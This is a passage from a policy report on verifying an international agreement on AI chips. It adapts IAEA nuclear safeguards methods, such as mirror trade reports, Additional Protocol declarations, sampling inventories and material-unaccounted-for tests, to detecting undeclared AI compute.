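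Both sides also need the same product codes, since customs codes are too broad to single out AI servers. If the exporter reports 1,250 servers and the importer reports 10,000 chips, both may be right, because each server may hold eight chips. Each report should give the chip model and the number of chips, whatever they are mounted in.

If someone replaces new chips with old ones in transit, the exporter's and importer's lists of serial numbers will differ even though their totals match. Server assembly complicates this check because chips may enter Mexico loose and leave for the United States inside servers with their own serial numbers. The assembler would have to file a list of the chips in each server. Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg (2015), in *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names to Increase the Efficiency and Timeliness*, suggest similarly linking nuclear containers to the batches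 inside them.

With good data, software could match more of the reports, leaving far fewer for staff to examine. At the recent growth rate, new chips would fill about 110,000 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks a year. If each rack crossed one border and had its own report, staff would have about 82,000 reports a year to examine when software matched 25% of them, and about 5,500 when it matched 95%.

When a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia, no chips are transferred, so the rental appears in neither country's trade report. States could apply mirror reporting to rentals too. Malaysia would report large foreign tenants of its data centers, and China would report large amounts of computing that its companies rent abroad. But tenants can use shell companies to hide their identity, so these reports would probably be less reliable than a list of hardware.

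### Diversion through third countries

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers supplied by Dell and Supermicro. Prosecutors alleged that the men had misled the suppliers about who would end up with the servers. The prosecutors later valued the transactions at $390 million, enough to buy about 12,000 H100s at 2025 prices. K. Shanmugam, a Singaporean minister, said that the servers probably contained Nvidia chips and had gone on to Malaysia. He did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

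Mirror reporting with serial numbers would have shown the servers arriving in Singapore, leaving and entering Malaysia. The suppliers' governments could have compared that route with what the buyers had promised. But if every country had reported honestly, all the entries would have matched, because the alleged lie was about the customer, not the number of servers.

Matching the reports would also have missed any later smuggling out of Malaysia, because a smuggler files no export report and a buyer of smuggled chips has a strong reason to keep them out of the importing country's report. Malaysia's records would still include the servers, so inspectors would have to count them on site.

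False paperwork can make exporters' and importers' reports agree even when chips are smuggled through an official border crossing. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a smuggling network that had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand and misdescribed the goods on shipping documents. The network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. If customs officers at both ends had relied on those documents, neither country would have reported any AI chips. Domestic sales records would have been more useful, since they could show that someone had bought the chips but never installed them.

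### Transfers that only one side reports, or neither

Comparing reports cannot reveal a transfer that both governments leave out. In 2017 Russia delivered at least four T-72B3 tanks to Belarus, but neither country included them in its report to the UN Register. Outsiders knew about the tanks from a public announcement and a military exercise. Chips would not be displayed in a military exercise, so two allies could probably hide a chip transfer more easily.

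When one country is outside the agreement, there is no second report to compare with the first. Seven members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to three non-members for 2023, and the OPCW had no import declarations to check them against. The MIRI draft would normally bar chip sales to non-members, so any such transfer would probably be illegal and reported by neither side.

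If chips never leave the country where they were made, no second government reports them, which matters most for China. Foreign suppliers could report some of the memory and manufacturing equipment used to make China's chips, but as China replaces these imports, other countries will have fewer records to compare with its declarations.

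## Wider declarations modelled on the IAEA Additional Protocol

A state with a secret stock of chips still needs buildings, electricity, cooling, servers and researchers to use the chips. An agreement could require states to declare those too. The IAEA widened nuclear declarations in this way in the 1990s, after discovering that Iraq had run part of a secret weapons program in buildings next to the ones IAEA inspectors visited.

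### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory at its Tuwaitha research center. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed points inside these facilities. Elsewhere on the site, Iraq was separating plutonium, converting uranium and testing enrichment equipment, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history written mostly at Brookhaven National Laboratory.

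Inspectors could not have found this program by checking the declared material, because the program had its own supply. Iraq produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate, and its safeguards agreement did not require it to report uranium at such an early stage of processing. Iraq also did not have to report work that involved no nuclear material, such as machining magnet parts or testing centrifuge rotors. The countries that sold Iraq centrifuge parts and special power supplies did not have to tell the IAEA. Some governments were tracking Iraq's purchases in the year before the Gulf War but did not pass on what they knew.

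In May 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that a state can add to its safeguards agreement.

### What Article 2 requires

Article 2 of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) covers the whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste:

| Subject | What the state declares | When |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed research | Fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material | Within 180 days, then yearly |
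| Private research | The same, but only for enrichment, reprocessing and some waste processing | Within 180 days, then yearly |
| Buildings | The use of every building on a nuclear site, with a map | Within 180 days, then yearly |
| Manufacturing | The scale of 15 listed activities, such as making centrifuge rotors | Within 180 days, then yearly |
| Plans | Approved plans for the next ten years | Within 180 days, then yearly |
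| Material outside normal accounting | Mines, early-stage uranium and thorium, exempted material and some waste | Mostly within 180 days, then yearly |
| Exports | Each export of listed equipment and materials, with its destination | Every quarter |
| Related places | Activities outside a site that the IAEA thinks may be connected to it | On request |
| Clarifications | More detail on any entry | On request |

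The state only has to make "every reasonable effort" to provide information about private research and related places. The IAEA and the state can also agree that the state will provide extra operating data for particular plants.

Yearly updates are due on May 15 and cover the previous calendar year, so a project that starts in January may not appear for 16 months. Export reports are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter. An importing state has 60 days to answer if the IAEA asks it to confirm an export.

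The Protocol bars the IAEA from checking this information "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors choose which places to visit and normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. If two entries conflict, the state gets a chance to explain before the IAEA draws any conclusion.

### How the entries check one another

The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) contain sample declarations for an invented country, Ruritania. One entry describes a study of enriching uranium with lasers and refers to building RA-18 at a nuclear research site. According to the site declaration, the agency running the study leases about a third of RA-18, which also contains a centrifuge workshop. The workshop has its own entry in the manufacturing declaration. The ten-year plan includes a laboratory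 test of the laser method. In the next update, the agency has expanded its work and leases half the building.

Suppose Ruritania had left the laser study out of its research declaration. The IAEA could still have asked why Ruritania's agency needed more space in an enrichment building, or what the planned laboratory test was based on. A determined government would remove the project from every list, so its declarations would agree with one another. But if another country reported selling enrichment lasers to Ruritania, the IAEA would have reason to ask where they were. The strongest checks therefore come from information the state does not supply itself.

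The sample also shows how a state might try to shrink a site. Ruritania has redrawn a boundary to exclude three buildings, which it says it sold to private companies. The guidelines recommend explaining such changes, and the IAEA can ask about the excluded buildings as places related to the site.

### Campus maps and closed sites

The building list is the easiest part to adapt to AI. An operator would give the floor area, use and main contents of every building on a data center campus. Inspectors who had counted the chips in one hall would know what the next hall should contain. The list would take little extra work, since operators already have floor plans. Ruritania's list for its research site has 26 entries, even with minor buildings such as the cafeteria and four security gates included.

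Wider declarations would place more of the reporting burden on a declared data center's neighbors. Under the IAEA's guidelines, ownership should not determine whether a building belongs to a site, so an ordinary cloud company on the same campus might have to describe its halls too. The Protocol allows "managed access" to sensitive places, where the host can, for example, cover proprietary equipment as long as inspectors can still answer their question. Data centers could use the same arrangement for confidential or classified halls.

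Data centers that are far apart can work together over fiber-optic cables, so some related buildings could not be identified from a map. The AI version of the "related places" rule should therefore let the verification body ask about any building with a high-capacity link to a declared cluster, however far away it is.

Closed sites also belong on the list. A nuclear plant that has shut down stays listed until its operator has removed or disabled the equipment essential for its use. A data center without AI chips may still have its power supply and cooling, so its owner could quickly install chips again.

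The owner of a closed site that stayed on the list would only have to file one entry a year and perhaps host an occasional visit. But the nuclear rule for leaving the list would not suit an owner who switched to ordinary cloud computing and still needed the site's power and cooling. Inspectors could instead confirm the new use of such a site and then check it occasionally.

### Planned capacity and power contracts

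Ten years is too long a planning period for AI, since the chips last only three to six years. A three-year plan would be more realistic. Each state would report how much AI computing capacity its companies planned to add and how much electricity they had contracted to buy for it. The verification body could compare these national totals with the early construction notices for individual sites. If contracts came to 2,000 MW and the announced sites needed only 1,500 MW, it could ask about the other 500 MW, which is enough to power more than 300,000 H100s.

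There could be innocent explanations, such as a company buying more power than it ends up using. Even power readings from a working site cannot by themselves distinguish AI training from climate simulations or financial modeling, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A power contract contains less information than such readings. As with construction notices, companies would want the figures kept confidential.

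The nuclear rule covers only plans that the "appropriate authorities" have approved. Governments routinely approve nuclear plants but seldom approve a technology company's investment plan, so an AI rule would have to apply when a company signed a contract or committed money.

### Equipment makers

The Protocol's manufacturing and export lists cover equipment mostly useful for nuclear work. About half of the 15 manufacturing activities concern enrichment. Rosenthal and colleagues write that states reached agreement only by limiting the cost to industry, and that neither list includes dual-use goods.

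Few things in a data center are as specialized as a centrifuge rotor. The best candidates for reporting are the boards that hold AI chips and the fast switches that connect them. If manufacturers had shipped 5,000 eight-chip boards to a country that declared 34,000 chips, the country would have to explain 6,000 empty places, some of which might be on spare boards. Manufacturers already keep sales records, so reporting would take little extra work, though they would want to keep their customers' names secret. For chips that China makes and uses itself, these reports would provide an outside check only if Chinese data centers bought the boards or switches abroad.

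Most cooling equipment would be a poor indicator of data centers, because hospitals and supermarkets buy similar chillers. The Protocol's treatment of graphite suggests a compromise. A state reports exports of very pure graphite only if they exceed 30 tonnes a year to one country and the state decides that the graphite is for reactors. Exporters of cooling equipment could similarly report only large orders for data centers. That would spare most of the industry from reporting, but it would depend on buyers telling the truth about how they would use the equipment.

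### Research declarations

A declaration of large-scale training research would describe each project's purpose, location and progress. It could expose a mismatch between a company's hardware and its stated work. For instance, a developer with 20,000 chips that declared only experiments on small models would have to explain what it was using the rest of the chips for.

Much important research needs little hardware, though. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, less than half the threshold in the MIRI draft. That corresponds to roughly 10²¹ FLOP in total, or three days' work for eight H100s at half speed. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

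Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. A declaration limited to big projects would miss many new ideas but could reveal later attempts to test them at scale. The MIRI draft already requires approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP, so a research declaration would add the most information about programs made up of many smaller runs.

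The Protocol separates state-backed research from private research, which states need only make a "reasonable effort" to report. The United States has separate forms for the two, listed in its *Report Handbook for Locations*. Private companies do most of the leading AI research, so copying this rule would put that research under the weaker duty. An AI agreement would have to oblige states to collect reports from their companies.

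Scher expects that an agreement restricting research would probably require high-risk organizations to declare themselves and accept monitoring. They might register research plans in advance, or have five or more employees from different divisions regularly attest that no banned research was under way. He estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers, few enough for this approach to be feasible. It would become less useful as AI systems took over more of the research, because these systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than people.

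Deciding which projects to declare would be harder for AI research than for nuclear research. The Protocol exempts basic science, and the IAEA's guidelines give two tests for borderline cases: whether the research would have a direct application if it succeeded, and whether that application would help develop one of the listed nuclear processes. A mathematical study of why training becomes unstable may be basic science, but a company could use the result to train a larger model almost immediately. If negotiators required reports on all such work, thousands of university groups would have to file them. Scher and colleagues want research restrictions to be as narrow as possible, and the reporting rule should be narrow too.

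Companies would probably resist this declaration more than any other, because a description of their research reveals how they use their computing hardware. Baker and colleagues consider that information more sensitive than information about who owns the hardware.

### Which IAEA tools transfer to AI

Krawec assesses how technically difficult it would be to adapt each of the IAEA's 24 tools to AI, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would support the tool and how long adapting it would take. Many of the tools measure nuclear material and have no direct use for AI. Inspectors could tell from dust in North Korea's laboratory when the country had extracted plutonium, but a chip leaves no comparable trace of what it has computed. Tools that collect and compare information transfer better to AI.

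Krawec discusses three tools in detail and rates the IAEA's database of public information as the most feasible to copy. The agency's software searches the web for nuclear keywords, adds new material twice a day and tags it by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard each item. A similar database for AI could collect research papers, patents, company announcements and shipping records. Independent researchers could build it without any government's permission. Krawec rates the feasibility of voluntary reporting by AI developers as medium and that of compulsory hardware inventories as low.

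These ratings measure how easily someone could start using a tool, not how much it would reveal. People running a secret project are unlikely to publicize it, so a public database would be weak evidence on its own but more useful alongside wide declarations. If a state declared no large training projects while one of its companies was hiring engineers to run a 10,000-chip cluster, the verification body could ask the state about that cluster. Krawec recommends combining public sources, voluntary disclosures and outside checks.

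### States that refuse

Adopting the Protocol is voluntary. Of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements in 2024, 137 also had a Protocol in force, according to the IAEA. The agency can reach only a narrower conclusion about a state without one. Some states with more than one nuclear facility have stayed out. In March 2009, Rosenthal and colleagues counted six among the non-nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Mexico has since brought a Protocol into force.

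The nuclear-weapon states set a more worrying precedent for AI. The United States accepted all the Protocol's measures, but China and Russia accepted only those related to their dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states. If wider AI declarations were optional, China could again accept only a few of them, and the verification body would get its fullest reports from countries with few chips.

Negotiators could avoid this by putting the wider declarations in the main agreement, but that might delay it. The IAEA's members took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to approve a text, even though the scandal had given them a strong motive and a defeated Iraq could not obstruct them. An AI agreement could start with campus maps and closed sites, which are easy to define and report, and add research once states had agreed on what to include.

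## What a verification body can certify

Governments that join an AI agreement will want regular confirmation that the others are keeping it, so the verification body has to turn its inspections and comparisons into a finding about each state. The IAEA does this every year, and for most states it uses one of two sentences. The weaker finding is that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities." The stronger one, called the broader conclusion, is that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities."

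### What each finding requires

The IAEA can make the weaker finding only if it has seen no indication that the state diverted declared nuclear material from peaceful use, or secretly produced or processed nuclear material at a declared site. The broader conclusion also requires no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the state, according to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*. The agency draws this conclusion only for states with an Additional Protocol, and only after it has evaluated the state as a whole and addressed any inconsistencies.

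A state can receive the weaker finding even if the agency strongly suspects it of hiding something. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) concluded that Syria's declared nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. Its background section repeated the agency's assessment that a building destroyed in 2007 was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Both statements can be true, but anyone who read only the first would get far too favorable an impression of Syria's compliance.

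Even the weaker finding depends on access. For 2025 the IAEA drew no conclusion about some of Iran's declared material, including a large amount of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors had been unable to verify it for nearly a year, according to the IAEA Board's resolution *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of United Nations* (2026).

### How many states receive the broader conclusion

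For 2024, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, and the weaker one for 61. It drew neither for the remaining state, probably Kyrgyzstan, which still used an outdated exemption for countries with little nuclear material. The agency no longer draws any conclusion about states that use that exemption.

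For 2025 the agency again drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The total of 138 matches the number of states that the agency counted as having both agreements in mid-2025.

The number of states receiving the broader conclusion rose slowly, from 69 for 2019 to 74 for 2022. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Lesotho received it for the first time for 2023, but the total stayed at 74, so another state must have lost it. A state can lose it without doing anything wrong. The European Union said the agency was again unable to draw the conclusion for Ukraine for 2025, because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from verifying some of its declared material.

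The IAEA has no fixed timetable for a first broader conclusion. According to DFAT's *The IAEAs Safeguards Statement for 2000*, an Australian government page, the agency made a separate finding for seven states in 2000. That was only three years after the Board approved the model Protocol. Japan and Canada each waited about five years after their Protocols took effect. The Protocol requires more agency staff during those first years but later saves work. According to teaching slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), inspections of ordinary power reactors can fall from four a year to one.

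Lesotho and Morocco waited about 13 years. Lesotho has almost no nuclear activity, so a long wait need not mean that inspectors suspect anything. An AI verification body would have less time, because many of the chips in a state's first declaration would wear out within five years, and the state would have replaced them before the body finished its first full evaluation.

### Why listed chips are easier to check

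If a share *p* of the listed chips is missing, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% are missing, a sample of 300 finds at least one gap with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The size of the list hardly matters, so 300 serial numbers are enough for a list of 50,000 chips or 5 million. But 1% of a long list is a lot of chips. For a state that lists 500,000, the required samples are:

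| Chips missing | Share of the list | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 5% | about 60 |
| 5,000 | 1% | about 300 |
| 500 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 130 | 0.026% | about 11,500 |

The last row gives the number of H100s that could, within ninety days, reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. If an inspector needed one minute per chip, 11,500 chips would take about 190 hours, or roughly three working days for a team of ten, plus travel. Even a strict standard would therefore require a manageable amount of work.

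The calculation assumes that inspectors choose the sample themselves, that the state cannot predict their choice, and that inspectors can reach every chip they choose and tell a real one from a fake. If an operator denies them access to three of the 300 chips, they should count those three as missing. Otherwise a state could pass the test by keeping inspectors out of the building where chips are missing.

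A sample drawn from the declared list cannot reveal unlisted chips, however large it is. To find those, inspectors have to search places, and random sampling works badly for that. Suppose a country has 5,000 buildings with enough power and cooling for 1,000 H100s, and one of them contains a secret cluster. Visiting 300 at random would give inspectors a 6% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, they would have to visit 4,750, so in practice they need information about where to look.

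### How the IAEA looks for what is missing

The IAEA assigns each state an evaluation group, which compares the state's declarations with inspection results and with information from outside sources, such as publications and other governments. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the method. The group identifies every technical route the state could take to get enough nuclear material for a bomb, such as diverting declared uranium or building a secret enrichment plant. It then estimates how long each route would take and classifies it as near-term (two years or less), medium-term or long-term (five years or more).

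Analysts pay the most attention to short routes and those that use the most sensitive material. They estimate how long a secret plant would take by using a model plant with standard processing times. They look for undeclared steps through short-notice visits and work at headquarters, where they also regularly reassess whether the state could enrich uranium or extract plutonium.

An AI verification body could make a similar list of routes to a forbidden training run. A state might use declared chips while monitoring was down, leave old chips out of its baseline declaration, smuggle in new ones, rent computing abroad or build its own chip factory. A state with a hidden stock of chips could start a run within weeks, whereas building a factory would take years. The body should therefore put much more effort into finding undeclared old chips than into finding secret factories.

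If the evaluation reveals nothing suspicious, the IAEA reports that it found "no indication" of undeclared material or activities. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the agency was to detect them if they existed. Suppose analysts initially think there is a 10% chance that a state has a secret data center. If their methods would detect such a site 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2%. If the methods would detect it only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 8%.

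Nobody knows the detection rate, because the sites that inspectors missed don't appear in any statistics. An AI verification body could estimate it by asking a cooperative government to hide a test cluster and seeing whether the body's analysts found it. One test would prove little, but a series of tests with clusters of different sizes would give the body some basis for its claims.

### Knowledge or judgment

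When the IAEA first made wide-scale use of safeguards designed for whole states rather than individual facilities, it limited them to states that had already received the broader conclusion, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, wrote that the reaction was "decidedly vitriolic" when the director general described the approach in a 2013 report. Some governments even questioned measures that the agency had used since the early 1990s.

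The main worry was that a state's reputation or alliances would influence the result. The Carnegie Moscow Center asked panelists how to respond to concerns that politics might make judgments by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more subjective, and perhaps discriminatory. At the agency's General Conference in September 2014, governments were still debating what should be the "primary basis for drawing conclusions", according to a meeting record (IAEA 2014).

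These critics are right that judgment plays a part. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center says that safeguards conclusions are becoming more qualitative and rely increasingly on expert judgment. The agency acknowledges this in its own rules, which allow it to draw the broader conclusion if it has found nothing that "in its judgement" would raise a concern.

American and Russian experts proposed limits on that judgment in *The Future of IAEA Safeguards*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. They want the agency to rely on inspections and other objective data, not on political assumptions about what a state intends. They also want its staff to describe their evidence to the Board and defend it in open discussion. An AI verification body would need similar rules, since the United States and China would each suspect it of favoring the other.

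The IAEA replied to its members' questions in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). In an announcement, it maintains that its conclusions rest on "a rigorous technical evaluation of information". It has since standardized much of the work. Experts from the European Commission and 13 countries, including Brazil, Russia and the United States, helped define the model plant and the industrial base that a secret program would need. The IAEA says the revised procedure gives "consistent, well documented, and reproducible results".

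Having analysts follow a set procedure is a good answer to the charge of bias, but a weaker one to doubts about accuracy. Two groups of analysts could follow the same procedure, reach the same conclusion and both miss a site that did not show up in their information. The broader conclusion is an expert judgment, even if the experts follow strict rules.

### The states the broader conclusion has never covered

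The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under "voluntary offer" safeguards agreements, each of them lists facilities that the IAEA may inspect, and the agency selects some of them. In 2023 it applied safeguards at only ten facilities across the five states. Its inspectors worked at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide in 2024.

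For these five states, the agency therefore concludes only that material in the selected facilities remained in peaceful use or that the state withdrew it as its agreement allows. A non-nuclear-weapon state may not withdraw material to make weapons. When choosing facilities, the agency considers whether inspections would meet obligations under other agreements, provide experience with new equipment or save money elsewhere. Catching cheating is not its main aim in choosing them.

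India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on particular facilities and materials, and the agency has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009. The broader conclusion has therefore never covered a state that had nuclear weapons at the time. South Africa received it after dismantling its bombs.

The gap matters for AI because the United States and China have the most chips and the most advanced AI developers. The IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion for several other important places in the chip supply chain, including Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan. But no international body has shown that it can certify the completeness of a declaration by a nuclear-armed great power, which has military sites it wants to keep secret and can resist pressure.

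An AI agreement based on voluntary offers would do almost nothing to stop dangerous training. The United States and China could each open ten commercial data centers to inspectors and train whatever they liked elsewhere. The MIRI draft avoids this by applying the same declaration rules to both countries. However, the verification body would then have to include classified data centers in its findings, which the IAEA has never had to do for either country's military nuclear facilities.

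### Three possible findings for AI chips

An AI verification body could make claims of three different strengths. The most modest would cover only the chips on a state's register:

> Inspectors chose 300 chips at random from the state's register of March 1, and found and identified all of them. We are 95% confident that at least 99% of the listed chips were present.

A verification body can achieve this soon after an agreement takes effect, provided that states admit inspectors. The wording includes the margin of error, unlike the IAEA's one-sentence findings. It should also give the number of chips on the register, so readers can see how many chips the remaining 1% might be.

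A stronger finding would cover undeclared sites above a stated size:

> From January to June we found no indication of an undeclared data center with a power capacity above 10 MW. We used satellite images, electricity and sales records, and visits to 40 places. We might have missed a site that the state had hidden.

Koopmanschap and Barten think sites of this size, about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, so this finding is realistic within a few years, but only if its last sentence is included. If a state were actively hiding sites, the body could make reasonably confident statements only about much larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, though not impossible, to conceal. Stating the size in megawatts makes sense because satellite images show cooling equipment, not chips, but the finding will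 become less reassuring as chips improve.

This finding's usefulness also depends on what the agreement forbids. Ten thousand H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a few days, but they would need more than six years to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP limit that Miotti and Aguirre propose. The finding would therefore be strong evidence that no single ordinary site had exceeded the higher limit, but almost no evidence about the lower one. It would not rule out a group of smaller sites working together to exceed either limit.

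The strongest finding would be the equivalent of the broader conclusion:

> We have accounted for all AI chips in the state.

No verification body could responsibly certify that all existing AI chips have been declared. It would need proof of what happened to old chips and a figure for past production far more accurate than today's public estimates. The IAEA can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use when it finds no indication of diversion or undeclared activity, partly because a secret nuclear program needs specialized plants and materials. Finding no indication of a secret AI cluster would be weaker evidence, because a cluster needs only ordinary buildings, electricity and chips that companies have been buying freely for years.

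The body could make a narrower claim about new chips:

> We have traced every AI chip that monitored factories have delivered to the state since January 1, 2028 to a declared site or a certificate of destruction.

Inspectors could reach this finding if they monitored all the major factories, including China's, and kept checking the chips after delivery. It would not cover a hidden stock of older chips. But if chips last three to six years, most of the older ones would have worn out by 2034. The finding would then cover nearly all the working AI chips in the state, unless the state had a secret factory or smuggled chips in from abroad.

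## When declared and observed compute differ

Before a verification body can certify a state's declaration, it has to deal with the places where its own count disagrees. Most of these discrepancies will have innocent causes, and each cause leaves different evidence:

| Cause | What inspectors would see | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Spares | Chips missing from the servers | The same serial numbers on a storeroom shelf |
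| Chips in transit | A dispatch notice with no receipt | Arrival at the stated destination within days |
| Failures | Scattered losses among heavily used chips | Repair records and the dead chips |
| Clerical error | A server entered twice, or a mistyped serial number | The manufacturer's sales list |
| Differing definitions | One side counts chips on loan or under repair and the other doesn't | Totals that agree once both sides count the same things |
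| Late filing | A gap that opens near a deadline and closes in the next update | Delivery papers dated before the count |

A government hiding chips would offer the same explanations, so inspectors need to check them against other evidence, such as which halls the chips are missing from. Chip failures are spread across many halls and months, whereas 2,000 chips missing from one hall suggest a single event, such as a lost delivery record or a theft.

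If inspectors observe less compute than was declared, someone may have removed chips, and if they observe more, someone may have bought chips without reporting them. Clerical errors should produce both shortfalls and surpluses. If the two were equally likely, ten sites with errors would all be short only about one time in a thousand. But owners who throw away dead chips without a certificate always create shortfalls, so inspectors would have to rule that out before concluding that a run of shortfalls points to removed chips.

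A gap between declared and observed compute is more suspicious than a larger, one-time gap if it recurs after the state says it has corrected its records, or if the state gives a new explanation each time inspectors disprove the last one.

### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors call the book inventory minus the measured inventory "material unaccounted for", or MUF. They compare it with the error they would expect from the measurements alone. For a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA's standard figure for that error (one standard deviation) is 1% of the plutonium handled, or 10 kg for a plant that handles 1,000 kg in a year.

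Suppose the books show 12 kg more than the measurements. That is more than the 8 kg the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb, but measurement error alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 23% of the time. A common alarm level is three standard deviations, or 30 kg here, which measurement error alone would exceed only about 0.3% of the time. A state could therefore take 8 kg without setting off the alarm, which is one reason inspectors also use cameras and seals.

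Repeated gaps are stronger evidence than a single one. If the same plant were 12 kg short four years in a row, the total would be 48 kg. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the expected error over four years is only 20 kg, and the chance of so large a shortfall from such errors alone is below 1%. Even then, the cause may be a consistent measurement error. In 2003 Japan reported that its Tokai plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than calculations predicted, about 3% of the total. A review explained all but 59 kg, mostly as plutonium that had ended up in waste.

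This test applies only partly to chips, because inspectors can count them exactly. A gap of 0.4% would attract no attention at a plutonium plant but needs an explanation at a data center. Inspectors can also use serial numbers to identify which chips are missing, whereas grams of plutonium are hard to tell apart.

Chip records contain errors, and a verification body could learn how many honest operators normally make. But these errors wouldn't follow the regular statistical patterns of errors in weighing and sampling. One lost form might cause a discrepancy of 5,000 chips, and a year might then pass without another mistake.

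The nuclear test is more useful when inspectors estimate the number of chips instead of counting them. If they work from power readings with a 2% error and an estimate of each chip's power draw with a 5% error, the combined error is about 5.4%, or 3,200 chips at a site that declares 60,000. An estimate of 63,000 is within that error, so it would not be a reason for suspicion, as it would be if inspectors had counted 63,000 chips.

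### Following the 2,200 missing chips

In the earlier inventory example, the books showed 555,000 chips and inspectors counted 552,800, so 2,200 were missing. The verification body first sends the state a confidential query listing the missing serial numbers. The state replies that 640 of the chips are spares in a storeroom the inspectors didn't enter. The inspectors do a recount and find all 640, which leaves 1,560 still missing.

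Next they check the records. Dispatch notices show that 576 of the chips, in eight 72-chip racks, were on trucks on the day of the count. The receiving site has since scanned them. A clerk had also entered 23 eight-chip servers twice, mistyping a digit the second time. The manufacturer confirms that it never issued the second set of 184 serial numbers. That leaves 800 chips missing.

All 800 chips came from one hall with 20,000 chips. The operator says they failed and it sent them to a recycler without waiting for a certificate. This is plausible. At the failure rate Meta reported for its Llama 3 training run, a hall of that size would lose 800 chips in about five months. On a site visit, inspectors could look for repair records spread over those months and for the chips' remains at the recycler. Finding both would show that the operator broke the rule on destruction but that the state hid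 nothing.

The same visit could instead suggest that the 800 chips were diverted rather than scrapped. They might have arrived only six weeks earlier, and the hall's power use might have dropped by 1 MW in a single night. That is about what 800 H100s draw, and chips failing one by one would have lowered it gradually. If the recycler also had no record of the chips and the state refused access to a nearby warehouse, the staff should refer the case to the governments that run the agreement.

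If the missing chips were H100s, 800 of them running at half speed would take 29 days to pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The steps from query to referral should therefore take days, not months, and inspectors should be able to visit the site before they finish the paperwork.

### South Korea

South Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1975. In November 1997, IAEA inspectors took samples from shielded rooms at a research reactor in Seoul and found two particles of uranium with traces of plutonium that did not match anything South Korea had declared. The sampling technique was fairly new, so the agency treated the result with caution. When the agency asked about plutonium in December 1999, South Korea did not admit to any work with it.

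South Korea also refused the agency's requests in December 2002 and April 2003 to visit a laser research center in Daejeon, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). It admitted inspectors in March 2004, after its Additional Protocol had taken effect, but did not allow them to take samples. It still said that its laser enrichment research used no nuclear material.

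By then a second set of samples from the Seoul reactor had confirmed the first. On March 31, 2004, South Korea acknowledged that scientists had separated plutonium there in 1982. On August 23, with its first declaration under the Protocol, it disclosed that scientists in Daejeon had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They produced about 200 milligrams, enriched to 10% on average and up to 77%. The government said it had discovered the experiments only that June.

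Inspectors arrived a week later and made two more trips by early November. They learned that South Korea had produced about 154 kg of uranium metal in the 1980s, some of it in work that the August declaration had left out. In October, after the agency asked about published information, South Korea disclosed another enrichment experiment, from 1979–81. South Korea gave inspectors access to scientists, records and dismantled equipment, and filed the missing reports.

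The amounts were tiny. South Korea said the irradiated fuel contained 0.7 grams of plutonium, less than a ten-thousandth of the 8 kg that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity. Dawn reported that a bomb core would need 15 to 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium.

On November 26, 2004, the Board's chair called the failure to report "of serious concern" in an agreed conclusion (IAEA 2004). The chair also noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and welcomed South Korea's cooperation. The Board did not find South Korea in non-compliance or report it to the UN Security Council.

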